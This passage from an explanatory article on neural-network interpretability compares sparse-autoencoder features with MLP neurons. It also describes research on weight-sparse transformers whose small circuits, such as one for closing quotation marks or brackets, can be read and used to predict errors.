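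A second test varied the share of input facts that belonged to five relations. The features for those relations were barely active when the input contained none of these facts, and became more active as the share increased. The neurons for the same relations were active even when the input contained none of them, which is consistent with each neuron contributing to several features.

The comparison favours features in two ways. First, the residual stream contains the accumulated output of all the layers so far, while a neuron belongs to one layer. Features taken from the MLP are a closer match, and they still had about 1.7 times the effect of neurons. Second, to remove a feature, Chen and colleagues also had to replace the original activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may do some damage even when no feature is removed. Neither problem explains why the features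 were easier to predict.

Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found that MLP neurons gave agreement circuits as small as those made from autoencoder features when they used their preferred method of ranking units. They add that neurons are part of the original network, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. An autoencoder can also split one concept over several features or merge a specific concept into another.

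Chen and colleagues measured how readable a single unit is, while Arora and colleagues measured how few units can do a task. A few hundred neurons can be enough for agreement even if most of them also respond to unrelated things elsewhere. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and see a need for better ways to group and describe them. Their results are a good reason to include neurons in any comparison, but they don't support the earlier expectation that one neuron usually stands for one concept.

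### Training for readable neurons

OpenAI researchers tried changing the networks instead of the method of analysis. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons in ordinary transformers activate in unpredictable patterns that do not match human concepts, which is nearly the opposite of the premise of the company's 2017 post. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

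For 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of each network that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary transformers with the same prediction loss. The circuit for closing a quotation used two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron was active at any opening quotation mark, single or double, and the other was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string was about to end, the attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied its type from the second.

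Both networks have units for quotation marks, but the units have different functions. Karpathy's LSTM needed a cell that stayed on throughout a quotation. The transformer does not need such a cell, because attention can access the opening mark directly.

A full explanation of a circuit can predict new errors, and confirming those predictions is stronger evidence than finding a good match between a neuron and a text. In another circuit, a model decided whether to end a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this average. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and an extra opening bracket in a comment could make it close a simple list with two brackets.

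Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. Even in the sparse models, some neurons responded to more than one thing, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

The researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary transformer, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, cover two simple tasks in a four-layer model.
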